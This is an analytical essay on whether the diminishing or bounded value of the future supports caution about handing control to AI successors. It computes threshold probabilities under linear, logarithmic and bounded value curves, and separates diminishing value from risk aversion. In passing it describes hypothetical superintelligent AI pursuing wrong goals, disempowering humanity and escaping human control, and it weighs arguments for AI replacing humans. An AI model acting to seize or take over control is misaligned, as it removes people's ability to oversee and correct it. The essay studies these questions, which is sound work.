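# Diminishing and bounded value of the future as a reason for caution about AI successors

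## A secure human future or a gamble on a vast successor

AI successors are artificial minds that would replace human beings as the world's main inhabitants and decision-makers. Whether people should ever hand the future to them depends partly on facts, such as how likely those minds are to build anything good. It also depends on how much better a vast civilization would be than a modest one, which is a question of value. On some ethical theories, each addition to the size or quality of the future adds less value than the one before, and the total may never pass a certain limit. Someone who accepts such a theory, and always chooses the option with the highest value on average, could still prefer a good human future to a gamble on a successor civilization billions of times larger than ours.

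People who work on AI already argue about handing over control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who saw no option for humanity after superintelligence except rule by an AI that is, with luck, benevolent. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco's AI circles count this "handover" among the better outcomes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recently rejected the idea, though Williams (2026) doubts him in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. A smaller group, the AI successionists, goes further. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines them as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would give it the world even if that meant human extinction. Torres dislikes the label because many who want "posthumans" to replace our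 species reject successionism and hope to become those posthumans themselves.

### The two options

The secure human future is a good civilization that is likely to last and is modest in size only by astronomical standards. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes one version, called "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, roughly twelve times as many as today, and they live on Earth or away from it as they prefer. All of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures to belong to. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth's environment has recovered, and there is little suffering among animals or artificial minds.

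In the successor gamble, humanity permanently hands control of the future to AI systems. These successors might fill a large part of reachable space with good lives, or they might create almost nothing of value. The gamble can fail even if humans survive. MacAskill and Assadi mention a superintelligence that disempowers humanity and makes a future worth close to nothing, yet conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

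Successors could be brilliant engineers and still have no experiences, so their civilization could look successful from the outside even though nothing in it is pleasant or painful to anyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, records the reasoning behind this worry. On this reasoning, value and meaning may depend on consciousness, so a world without it would be worthless. Someone who thinks that knowledge or beauty is good even when nobody enjoys it would dispute this premise and see some value in such a civilization.

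The other danger is that the successors may want the wrong things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example, which *The Misfit Prodigy* retells. An AI given the task of raising a paperclip factory's output improves itself to serve that goal, and could end up turning everything within reach into paperclips. A galaxy full of paperclips would not be a good outcome, and less silly goals could also end badly. MacAskill and Assadi point out that people with immense resources might spend them on endless temples to a favoured god, and AI systems could inherit such a project.

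Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, think it very likely that superintelligent AI would pursue the wrong goals, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Problem*. MacAskill and Assadi reject a quick argument for the same conclusion, which infers it from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worth nothing. They note that almost all arrangements of matter also fail to be a working car, yet General Motors still makes cars. The chance of failure depends on the range of things successors are likely to build, and nobody has good evidence about that. The case for caution is therefore considerably stronger if it doesn't require a precise estimate of that chance.

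Treating the gamble as all or nothing is a simplification. MacAskill and Assadi argue that different groups might divide up space and use their shares well or badly, so the future could fall anywhere between worthless and excellent. But two possible outcomes are enough to show how the reasoning works, and they make the arithmetic far easier to follow.

### Outcomes, axiologies and expected value

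In this debate, an outcome is a complete way the world might go, including everyone who ever lives. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which, and by how much. Greaves and Ord give the two most famous examples in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. On the Total View, an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and on the Average View, it is people's average lifetime wellbeing. They compare a population of 4 people with a wellbeing of 50 each and a population of 16 people with 25 each. The larger population is better on the Total View, by 400 to 200, but the smaller one is better on the Average View, by 50 to 25.

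An axiology does not settle what anyone ought to do. A person can accept the Total View and still believe that an act can be wrong even when it leads to the best outcome, for instance because it breaks a promise or violates someone's rights. Many objections to the successor gamble are of this kind. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into a handover, a fair question even if the handover were sure to produce a paradise. The argument from diminishing value is narrower, since it concerns only how good the possible outcomes are.

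Since nobody knows which outcome an act will bring about, an axiology needs to be combined with a rule for weighing uncertain results. The usual rule is to maximise expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose a fast boat has one chance in ten of reaching 50 stranded sailors, while a slower boat will certainly rescue 4. If each rescue counts the same, the fast boat has an expected value of 5 rescues and the slow boat 4, so the rule favours the fast boat, even though it will probably rescue nobody. The rule only works with an axiology that specifies how much better one outcome is than another, because knowing only that 50 rescues are better than 4 would not be enough to choose between the boats.

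### How value can grow with the amount of good

The amount of good in a future and the value of that future are separate quantities, and the whole argument turns on the relation between them. MacAskill and Assadi write the relation as a formula. Add up the wellbeing of every individual, counting anyone who never exists as zero, and then apply a function *f* to the sum:

*V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)*

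Here each *w* is one individual's wellbeing and *V* is the value of the outcome. The shape of *f* determines how much a bigger future is worth.

Value is linear when it doubles whenever the amount of good doubles. Bottle deposits work this way, since the thousandth bottle returned earns as much as the first. The Total View is linear in total wellbeing because *f* leaves the sum unchanged.

Value is concave when it keeps rising with the amount of good but each added unit contributes less. Money is an everyday example, since an extra thousand pounds can change a poor family's year but a millionaire may not notice it. Bostrom (2003) remarks in *Astronomical Waste* that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. That remark is about what wealth does for one person. It is more surprising to claim that the value of the future is concave, because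 this means the billionth happy planet adds less to the world than the first did, even if its people are just as happy.

Bounded value has a ceiling that it cannot exceed, however much good there is. If someone keeps torches for power cuts and each has an even chance of working, the chance of having light is 1/2 with one torch, 3/4 with two and 7/8 with three. Each further torch raises the chance a little, but no number of them can raise it above 1. MacAskill and Assadi's example of a function with a ceiling is the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which approaches 1 as the amount of good increases. It is about 0.76 for one unit of good, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. On this scale, a civilization with three units of good already has nearly all the value possible.

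Diminishing returns lead to a ceiling in the torch and tanh examples, but they do not always do so. The logarithm to base 10 rises from 1 to 2 as the amount of good goes from 10 to 100, and from 2 to 3 as it goes from 100 to 1,000. Each further step takes ten times as much good as the step before, so the curve soon looks almost flat, but with enough good it can reach any value, however high. The felt brightness of a light and the loudness of a sound also grow approximately with the logarithm of physical intensity. Concave value can therefore be bounded or unbounded, and the difference matters most when somebody offers a prize of unlimited size.

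### What linear value implies

The successor gamble is attractive because the universe is so large. Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that contains our own. He assumed that it has about 10 trillion (10^13) stars and that around 10 billion (10^10) biological humans could live around an average star. That gives 10^23 people at once, a trillion times the population of common-sense utopia.

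Minds running on computers would raise the figure enormously. On an estimate that Bostrom cites, machinery built around a star could use its energy to perform 10^42 operations per second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. That would be enough for 10^25 simulated minds per star, or 10^38 across the supercluster. These inputs are rough, and some assume technology that is still theoretical. Bostrom says that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge. The supercluster is also a small part of the space that a civilization might reach.

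He concluded that humanity should focus on reducing the risk of disaster rather than hurry or gamble. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while a disaster on the way would lose all of it. He estimated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point.

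That is an argument for the secure human future if that future still allows expansion into space. But a secure future might rule expansion out. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any event that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. A civilization that stays forever at a trillionth of the size it could have reached would seem to fit that definition, however happy its people are. The choice is hard if the future cannot be both secure and vast.

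Suppose, for illustration, that the secure human future contains 1 unit of good, a successful successor civilization contains 10 billion units, and a failed one contains none. The 10 billion figure is low compared with Bostrom's estimates. If one unit represents a hundred billion people, 10 billion units represent 10^21 people, a hundredth of his estimate for biological humans alone. Setting the value of failure at zero leaves out futures full of suffering, which would be worse than nothing.

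If value is linear, a unit of good is a unit of value. A gamble that succeeds with probability *p* then has an expected value of *p* × 10 billion, while the secure human future, treated as certain, is worth 1. The gamble is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1 in 10 billion. This threshold probability, the lowest chance of success at which the gamble is as good as the secure human future, is slightly less than the chance that a fair coin lands heads 33 times in a row. No human future is perfectly secure, but allowing for this barely changes the threshold. If common-sense utopia had only a 90 per cent chance of lasting, and were otherwise worth nothing, the threshold would fall to 0.9 in 10 billion.

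If value is linear, the gamble on successors has the higher expected value even for someone very pessimistic about AI. Someone who thinks successors have a 99.9999 per cent chance of producing nothing good still gives them a one-in-a-million chance of producing 10 billion units of value. That chance is worth 10,000 units, ten thousand times as much as the secure human future. The result could change if the human future kept its options open instead of staying modest permanently. With even a one-in-a-thousand chance of later growing safely to the full 10 billion units, the human future would have an expected value of about 10 million units, and the gamble would need a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of success to beat it.

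Most people would find the linear verdict hard to accept. MacAskill and Assadi consider a much more favourable gamble, in which they would give up a certain common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction in the near term. They report that, intuitively, no possible future seems good enough to justify taking it. If the better future were worth 10 billion times as much as the utopia, linear value would make the gamble worth 10 million times as much as the utopia.

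For anyone who ranks options by expected value, their refusal implies that value has a ceiling. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future is never better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, then no future can be more than a thousand times as valuable as common-sense utopia, which is not a very high ceiling by cosmic standards. MacAskill and Assadi take the intuition seriously as a reason to think that value is bounded, although they also raise several objections to theories that bound it.

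An intuition about a bet can have other sources, however. People may recoil from the 99.9 per cent because they believe that nobody has the right to stake everyone's life, because they dislike risk itself, even when the stakes are measured in value, or because they distrust anyone who claims to know the odds. Each of these reasons would justify caution even if value rose in direct proportion to the amount of good. The argument from diminishing value does not rely on any of them. It keeps the rule of expected value but has value rise more slowly as the amount of good grows, which raises the chance of success that a gamble must offer. The question is then whether the value of outcomes alone can justify caution about AI successors.

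## How diminishing value raises the odds a gamble must offer

The value of outcomes can justify caution on its own if four premises are true.

1. Value levels off near the scale of the secure human future. A civilization billions of times larger would be better, but nowhere near billions of times better.
2. People can actually choose the secure human future, and it lasts with probability *q*. If it collapses, the result is worth about nothing.
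3. The successor gamble succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise it also yields about nothing.
4. The option with the higher expected value is the better one.

Both *q* and *p* are forecasts, so people who agree completely about ethics can still disagree about whether to gamble.

Because failure is worth nothing on either side, only the successes contribute to the sums. The human future therefore has an expected value of *q* × *V*(secure) and the gamble has one of *p* × *V*(successor). The gamble is better only if

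*p > q × V(secure) / V(successor)*

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. It depends only on how many times better the vast civilization would be than the modest one, so calculating it doesn't require estimating the absolute value of either.

### Thresholds on different curves

Suppose again that the secure human future contains 1 unit of good, that a successful successor civilization contains 10 billion, and that the human future is certain to last (*q* = 1). The threshold then depends only on the curve that turns good into value. The last column of the table replaces the 10 billion units with 10^36, which is roughly the result if Bostrom's 10^25 simulated minds per star lived around each of the 10^22 star systems that MacAskill and Assadi count as accessible.

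| Value of *x* units of good | Secure human future | Successful successors | Threshold | Threshold with 10^36 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (linear) | 1 | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^36 |
| √*x* | 1 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10^18 |
| ln(1 + *x*) | 0.69 | 23 | 3% | 0.8% |
| *x*/(*x* + *c*), *c* = 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| *x*/(*x* + *c*), *c* = 1 | 0.5 | almost 1 | 50% | 50% |
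| *x*/(*x* + *c*), *c* = 0.1 | 0.91 | almost 1 | 91% | 91% |

The curve *x*/(*x* + *c*) has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of that when the amount of good, *x*, equals *c*. When *c* is 1, the secure human future is already worth half the maximum, so the best successors imaginable could only double its value. They would need at least an even chance of success to be worth the risk.

Diminishing value alone gives surprisingly little reason for caution. On the square-root curve, the last of the 10 billion units adds only about 1/200,000 as much value as the first, but the successor civilization is still worth 100,000 times as much as the human one. Someone who thought the gamble had one chance in a thousand of succeeding should therefore take it, since its expected value would be a hundred times that of the safe option.

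The 3 per cent threshold for the logarithm depends on the unit used to count people. The curve ln(1 + *x*) is almost straight while *x* is well below 1 and bends after that, so counting in units of a hundred billion people puts the bend at the size of common-sense utopia. If we count single people instead, the secure future has 10^11 units, the successors have 10^21, and the threshold rises to 52 per cent, although the formula looks the same. The linear and square-root thresholds don't depend on the unit.

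The logarithm's lack of a ceiling is a problem in the thought experiment of *St. Petersburg Demon*, in which a demon is about to create a universe with 10 happy people. He offers a bet on three dice. If they all show six, he will create nothing. Otherwise, he will double the number of people and offer the same bet again. If value is linear in the number of people, each bet looks worth taking, but anyone who takes them all eventually rolls three sixes and ends up with nothing. On a logarithmic curve, the bettor would refuse to go on doubling people at around 10^65 of them, but the demon could then offer to double the value instead, and the betting would resume. It stops for good only if no possible universe is twice as good as the one already on offer. On the bounded curve with *c* = 1, the bettor stops at about ten trillion people.

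AI successors would have no such powers and could use only the matter and energy within reach. Even 10^36 units of good would lower the logarithmic threshold only to 0.8 per cent. In practice, then, a logarithmic value function that flattens early enough can support nearly as much caution as a bounded one.

A high ceiling on value gives little reason for caution. When *c* is one million, value is bounded, but the gamble is still worth taking at anything better than one chance in a million, because there is so much room above the modest future. The case for caution depends on where the curve flattens. Someone who gives successors a 5 per cent chance of success will prefer a guaranteed human future only if *c* is below 19.

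### Where the ceiling might be

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the theory behind such curves bounded total utilitarianism. It is the version of *V = f(total wellbeing)* in which *f* has an upper limit. Everyone's wellbeing counts equally toward the total, whether they are the first person or the trillionth, and *f* applies only to that total.

MacAskill and Assadi report an intuition against accepting a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction when common-sense utopia is guaranteed. This intuition is the evidence for a low ceiling, but on the bounded curve it requires only that *c* is at most 999, and a ceiling that high would still favour handing over to successors with a one-in-fifty chance of success. The argument for caution therefore depends on their stronger claim that, from a common-sense perspective, utopia seems to have a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. If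 that fraction is a half, *c* is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent. If it is a tenth, *c* is 9 and the threshold is 10 per cent.

A less exotic gamble may be a better test of it, such as giving up a guaranteed utopia for a 10 per cent chance of a civilization fifteen times its size, with extinction otherwise. If value is linear in size, the gamble is worth 1.5 times as much as the guaranteed utopia. Anyone who refuses it on grounds of value alone must think that fifteen utopias are less than ten times as good as one. On the bounded curve, this means that *c* is below 27. The gamble involves no tiny probabilities or cosmic numbers that could distort people's judgement, though a horror of extinction still might.

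MacAskill and Assadi discuss a ceiling on value as a possible defence of what they call Dichotomy, the claim that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. They do not rely on this defence, and reply that the ceiling would have to lie within a fairly small range, low enough for most futures to come near it but high enough that the world is not near it already. If the world were already near it, there would be little left to gain by protecting the long-term future.

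The case for caution about successors faces a similar constraint. Setting *c* at 0.001 would raise the threshold to 99.9 per cent, but a civilization with today's population, about a twelfth of utopia's, would then have 98.8 per cent of all possible value if its people were as happy as utopia's and it lasted as long. Growing to the size of utopia would add about one percentage point. Avoiding that result while still refusing a 5 per cent chance of success requires a *c* between perhaps 0.1 and 19. That range spans about two orders of magnitude, on a scale where successor civilizations could span thirty-six.

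It would be quite a coincidence if the ceiling fell at a hundred billion people, since that is just the population MacAskill and Assadi chose for their picture of utopia, and nothing in the idea of wellbeing singles it out. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) are sceptical of bounds more generally. They allow that extra years of happy life might have bounded value for a person, though they don't believe it, and they find the idea even less plausible for other goods. A defender can coherently answer that the intuition about utopia comes first and the curve merely records it, but then the curve adds no independent support to the intuition.

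The threshold can fall sharply even if most of what matters levels off. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom allows that one part of the good, such as diversity, might grow more slowly as the population increases, but he points out that the case for a vast future survives as long as some significant component keeps adding up. That component can be very small. Suppose we add a linear term worth one millionth of a point per unit of good to the bounded curve with *c* = 1. The value of utopia barely changes, but the successor civilization gains an extra 10,000 points, and the threshold drops from 50 per cent to about 1 in 20,000. So a cautious person has to believe that practically everything of value levels off, or that whatever does not is worth well below one ten-billionth of a point per unit.

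### If humanity is at risk anyway

So far this section has assumed that the human future is certain to last, which is optimistic. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because declining to build it would leave people exposed to disease, ageing and other dangerous technologies that may emerge. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated.

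If the human future has only a 30 per cent chance of lasting (*q*) and *c* stays at 1, the threshold falls from 50 per cent to 15 per cent. Someone who gives successors a 20 per cent chance of success should now hand over, because the gamble is worth 0.20 and the human future 0.15, even though their ethics haven't changed and they are no more optimistic about AI. If value is linear, the threshold is already tiny, so the same drop in *q* would hardly matter.

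A steady 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per century leaves about a 30 per cent chance of surviving 120 centuries, so that figure is not especially gloomy over long periods. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad describes the pattern of risk that would make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable: fewer than 50 centuries of elevated danger, followed by a risk below 1 per cent per century, with each century better than the last. Thorstad examines three arguments for expecting this pattern and finds them unconvincing. On a bounded curve, though, the human future can be worth a great deal without lasting for aeons. If it produced half a unit of good before ending, it would still have two-thirds of the value of a full unit.

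AI could also improve humanity's odds. Some of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* expect AI to extend human intelligence and so help people deal with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. They conclude that AI is more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it. If humans can get this protection while staying in charge, it raises the threshold for moving towards an AI-run world, although people often hear it as an argument for the move. Raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise the threshold from 15 to 40 per cent.

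Others in the same study want machines to carry Earth-origin life, or at least a record of human knowledge and DNA, into space in case humanity dies out on Earth. Their proposal suggests a third option, which is to keep the human future going and hand over only if it starts to fail. With *q* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.2, this plan has an expected value of 0.15 from the human future plus 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from the later handover. The total of 0.29 beats both original options. The plan beats an immediate handover whenever *p* is below 50 per cent, however poor humanity's prospects are. The two differ only in cases where humanity would have lasted, and an immediate handover then swaps a sure 0.5 for a chance *p* of almost 1.

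The plan works only if the collapse is slow enough for people to see it coming and if successors would do as well later as they would now. A fast pandemic might leave nobody to hand over to successors. The more likely such sudden disasters are, the closer the threshold moves back to 15 per cent. The plan has little appeal if value is linear, since it would reduce the chance of ending up with a vast civilization from 20 per cent to 14 per cent.

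### Successors that fall short of the best

The premise that a failed gamble yields about nothing is much harder to defend on a bounded curve than on a linear one. Successors that care only slightly about good lives might spend a millionth of their resources on them and the rest on things of no value. They would still create 10,000 units of good. This outcome loses 99.9999 per cent of the possible value if value is linear, but only about 0.01 per cent on the bounded curve with *c* = 1.

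So bounded value calls for better odds of success, but far more outcomes count as success. Suppose a forecaster gives successors a 1 per cent chance of using all resources well, a 59 per cent chance of using only a millionth of them well, and a 40 per cent chance of creating nothing good. If only the first outcome counts, the gamble fails the 50 per cent test. It passes, with an expected value of 0.60, if the flawed successors are counted at their value on the curve. MacAskill and Assadi add that the remaining resources must not go towards producing bad things, which could outweigh the good.

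A failure is as bad as the argument assumes only if it produces almost nothing of value. Even a single unit of good, one ten-billionth of the full prize, would match the secure human future. Successors without any experiences might fall short of that if only conscious lives matter, but successors with odd tastes and a little sympathy probably would not. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often assign low value to such futures because of a stereotype, in which an AI that escapes human control is something like the paperclip maximiser or has random preferences. The evidence for this is a Twitter poll, which is thin, and it concerns why people hold the view rather than what AI systems would do. Still, someone who appeals to bounded value needs a better reason than the paperclip story for thinking that failure would produce nothing of value.

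Humans might also survive the failure. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats it as likely that AI systems will keep nearly everything and people will live on with a relatively tiny share of the resources, free to live as well as that share allows. If value grows linearly with resources, this would be a disaster unless the AI systems did something worthwhile with the rest. On a bounded curve, it would be worth just as much as the secure human future, provided the share was enough for common-sense utopia and people could rely on keeping it. Such outcomes make the gamble less frightening, but they can't make it attractive by themselves because they offer nothing the safe option lacks.

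Dividing space is one way to get the attractive part as well. An essay from Forethought on handing control to AIs proposes a deal in which current values govern the region around us and distant places are used to produce as much value as possible. On the curve with *c* = 1, a human region containing one unit would provide half of the ceiling, and successful successors elsewhere would add the other half. If they had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, a reliable deal would be worth 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 from the human future alone. But if a broken deal meant losing everything, the deal would be worth making only if it had at least a 91 per cent chance of holding. If value is bounded, people whose own region is safe are quite hard to tempt with distant galaxies, and they have a lot to lose by trusting a partner who might take that region.

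### The cost of waiting

The obvious alternative to deciding now is to wait, and how much value we would lose by waiting depends heavily on the curve. If value is linear, the absolute loss is very large. Bostrom calculates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives, even without counting simulated minds. Suppose a delay of ten million years reduced a successor civilization's 10 billion units by 1 per cent. Linear value would also fall by 1 per cent, but value on the bounded curve with *c* = 1 would fall by only about a trillionth of the ceiling.

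Because delay loses so little value, even a small gain in safety can justify a long wait. The main reason to hurry is that something could go wrong in the meantime. If successors already had a 60 per cent chance of success, above the 50 per cent threshold, waiting a century with a 1 per cent risk of losing everything over that time would still be better if the extra research raised their chance to at least 60.6 per cent.

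This calculation does not account for who is alive when the good things arrive. About 170,000 people die every day, and for many of them a delay could mean missing treatments that superintelligence might have developed. Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people, and supposes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, if it goes well and medicine can keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching immediately then increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97 per cent.

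Bostrom's calculation uses the same threshold formula, with years of life in place of happy populations, so a success probability above 40/1,400, or 2.9 per cent, is enough. Diminishing value also raises the required chance of success here. Bostrom represents people's preferences about extra years with a mildly concave curve from health economics, and the standard form of that curve would raise the threshold in this simple choice to about 7 per cent. In his fuller models, where safety improves over time, the curve makes longer delays optimal and somewhat reduces the risk at launch, but it doesn't change the overall picture very much.

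Those extra centuries come from AI that cures people without replacing them. Successors that replaced humanity would not necessarily provide them, so the deaths during a delay are a reason to hurry towards useful AI but a much weaker reason to hurry towards a handover. Still, waiting loses little only if we count total wellbeing, regardless of who has it. Someone who gives special weight to people already alive could accept a low ceiling on the value of the future and still not want to wait, because of those deaths.

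### Why the argument does not favour humans

Humans appear in the premises only because the modest civilization available is a human one. The function *f* applies to total wellbeing from any source, and a happy artificial mind adds as much to that total as an equally happy person.

This leaves the argument with no reply to Shiller's case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which does not appeal to the size of the universe. Shiller argues that human lives go much less well than they could because evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, and left us with ageing bodies, desires we cannot satisfy and a tendency to be cruel to one another. Artificial beings could have better lives and use the Earth's finite resources more efficiently. Shiller thinks that once we can create such beings, the decent thing would be to leave the planet to them and let humanity come to a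 comfortable end, perhaps through successively smaller generations. He rules out forcing this on anyone.

Suppose that such a replacement would produce three units of good where humans would produce one. If value is linear, it would need a 33 per cent chance of success. On the bounded curve with *c* = 1, it would need 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a civilization 10 billion times as good in linear terms. Shiller, however, assumes that we will be able to build minds with every morally relevant feature of our own and that leaving out our vices will be comparatively easy. If he is right, the chance of success could be well above 67 per cent, and bounded value would then favour replacement too. A cautious person therefore has to dispute his forecasts or find a reason to care about humanity that does not depend on total wellbeing.

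The same arithmetic applies with the roles reversed. If a small, stable society of happy artificial minds already lived on Earth, the arithmetic would count against replacing it with human settlers who had a 10 per cent chance of filling the galaxies with good lives and would otherwise die out.

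## How diminishing value differs from risk aversion

Suppose someone chooses a secure human future over a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of a civilization five times as large and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. She may believe that five times as many happy people would be less than twice as good. She may think they would be five times as good, but that staking so much value on chance is bad in itself. Or she may give a 30 per cent chance much less than 30 per cent of the weight she gives a certainty. Any of these would explain her choice, but the argument from diminishing value relies only on the first.

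Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* illustrates the difference with two people who both prefer $50 to a coin-flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, so a second $50 would hardly help her. She resembles someone who thinks that the value of the future levels off. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he is averse to risk itself and would rather be sure of getting something than risk ending up with nothing.

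### One name for two attitudes

Economists usually call both Alice and Bob risk-averse, because the standard theory of choice treats them alike. In expected utility theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and a rational person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. On this theory, anyone who prefers $50 to the coin-flip must gain more utility from the first $50 than from the second, and anyone whose utility rises by less with each extra dollar will never prefer a gamble to its average payout in cash. Turning down fair bets on money and having diminishing utility of money are therefore the same property. The economist Menahem Yaari complained that they are really "horses of different colors", and *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) starts from his remark.

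Using "risk aversion" for both diminishing value and pure risk aversion is confusing in a debate about the future because it leaves open what the person is averse to risking, though it causes little trouble when the aim is only to predict which bets people accept. Beckstead and Thomas separate aversion to risk in the size of a payoff from aversion to risk in its value. Someone who would rather save 10 lives for certain than have equal chances of saving 9 or 11 is averse to risk in the number of lives. If she thinks the eleventh rescue adds less value than the tenth, she may still be neutral about risk in value. Pure risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a lottery with the same expected value when the stakes are measured in value itself.

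Someone who believes value is bounded is risk-averse in the economists' sense, because she turns down some gambles that would raise the expected amount of good. But she has no pure risk aversion, because she ranks every gamble by its expected value.

### Two ways of being averse to risk itself

Expected utility theory represents pure risk aversion with a second curve, applied to the first, that converts value into utility. Suppose value is linear, so that the secure human future is worth 1 and the successor civilization 10 billion, but the chooser's utility is *v*/(*v* + 1), where *v* is value. The human future then has a utility of 0.5 and the successors have almost 1, so the threshold probability is 50 per cent, the same as for bounded value with *c* = 1. This chooser and a risk-neutral chooser with that bounded value will agree about every possible gamble, because both average *x*/(*x*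 + 1). They disagree only about whether the curve describes how good the outcomes are or the chooser's attitude to risk.

The two curves can also be combined. A square-root value curve on its own gives a threshold of 1 in 100,000. If the chooser's utility is also the square root of value, 10 billion units of good have a utility of about 316, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 316, or 0.3 per cent.

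Buchak's own proposal, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the outcomes alone and changes the weight of the probabilities. For a gamble that yields the better outcome *x₂* with probability *p* and the worse outcome *x₁* otherwise, the score is

*REU = u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]*

The calculation starts from the worst result and adds the possible improvement, weighted by *r(p)*, where *p* is the probability of the improvement and *r* is a risk function. The function has *r(0) = 0* and *r(1) = 1*, and it never decreases as *p* rises. If *r(p) = p*, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If *r(p) = p²*, a coin flip between nothing and $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values each dollar equally.

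With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts with the worst payout and adds the increase to each better payout in turn, multiplied by *r* of the chance of getting at least that better payout. A gamble that pays $1 half the time, $2 a quarter of the time and $4 a quarter of the time has an average payout of $2. The chance of getting at least $2 is 1/2 and the chance of getting $4 is 1/4, so with *r(p) = p²*, the gamble's score is 1 + (1/4 × 1) + (1/16 × 2), or about $1.38.

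Buchak argues that a rational person must decide how far to give up a guarantee of something good for a chance of something better, because her desires and beliefs don't settle this. Expected utility theory requires everyone to decide it in the same way, but Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ. Squaring the probability suits people who especially want certainty, since raising a chance from 90 to 100 per cent then adds 0.19 to its weight, while raising it from 0 to 10 per cent adds 0.01. Stefansson and Bradley (2019), in *What is risk aversion?*, object that a separate risk function makes attitudes to risk wholly distinct from desires. Their objection has some force here, because a person who wants humanity to have a secure future seems to be expressing a desire.

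### Tests that separate them

The most direct way to distinguish diminishing value from risk aversion is to compare outcomes that involve no risk. Suppose we could be certain of getting either a civilization of 100 billion happy people or one of 200 billion that lasts just as long. If value follows *x*/(*x* + 1), with *x* = 1 for the smaller civilization, the larger one is only a third better (0.67 against 0.5). Someone who is cautious purely because of risk can consider the larger one exactly twice as good and still refuse to gamble for it.

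An easier test is to keep increasing the prize. The table shows the lowest chance of success each kind of chooser would accept when the alternative is a guaranteed human future with 1 unit of good.

| Value and attitude to risk | Threshold with 10 billion units | Threshold with 10^36 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value, no risk aversion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^36 |
| Value *x*/(*x* + 1), no risk aversion | 50% | 50% |
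| Linear value *v*, utility *v*/(*v* + 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Linear value, *r(p) = p²* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10^18 |
| Value *x*/(*x* + 1), *r(p) = p²* | 71% | 71% |

Squaring the probabilities makes a chooser with linear utility far more careful, but she will still take a gamble if the prize is large enough. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, a gamble that yields *y* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, scores *r(p)* × *u(y)*, which grows without limit as *y* increases unless utility is bounded. To refuse a one-in-a-million chance of success however good the successors might be, a chooser needs a ceiling on value or on utility, or a risk function that ignores small chances completely.

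This test does not distinguish a ceiling on value from a ceiling on utility, since their rows match. But it shows that weighting probabilities can't replace either ceiling when the stakes are astronomical.

A third test uses a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. According to Buchak, most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The version below replaces the money with futures. Extinction has a value of 0, the secure human future 1, and a better civilization 2.

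| Option | Chance of 2 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 0 | Expected value | Score with *r(p) = p²* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A chooser who squares probabilities prefers A to B but D to C. She will not accept even a 1 per cent risk to a guaranteed future, but when extinction is already likely, she accepts the same extra 1 per cent risk for the chance of something better.

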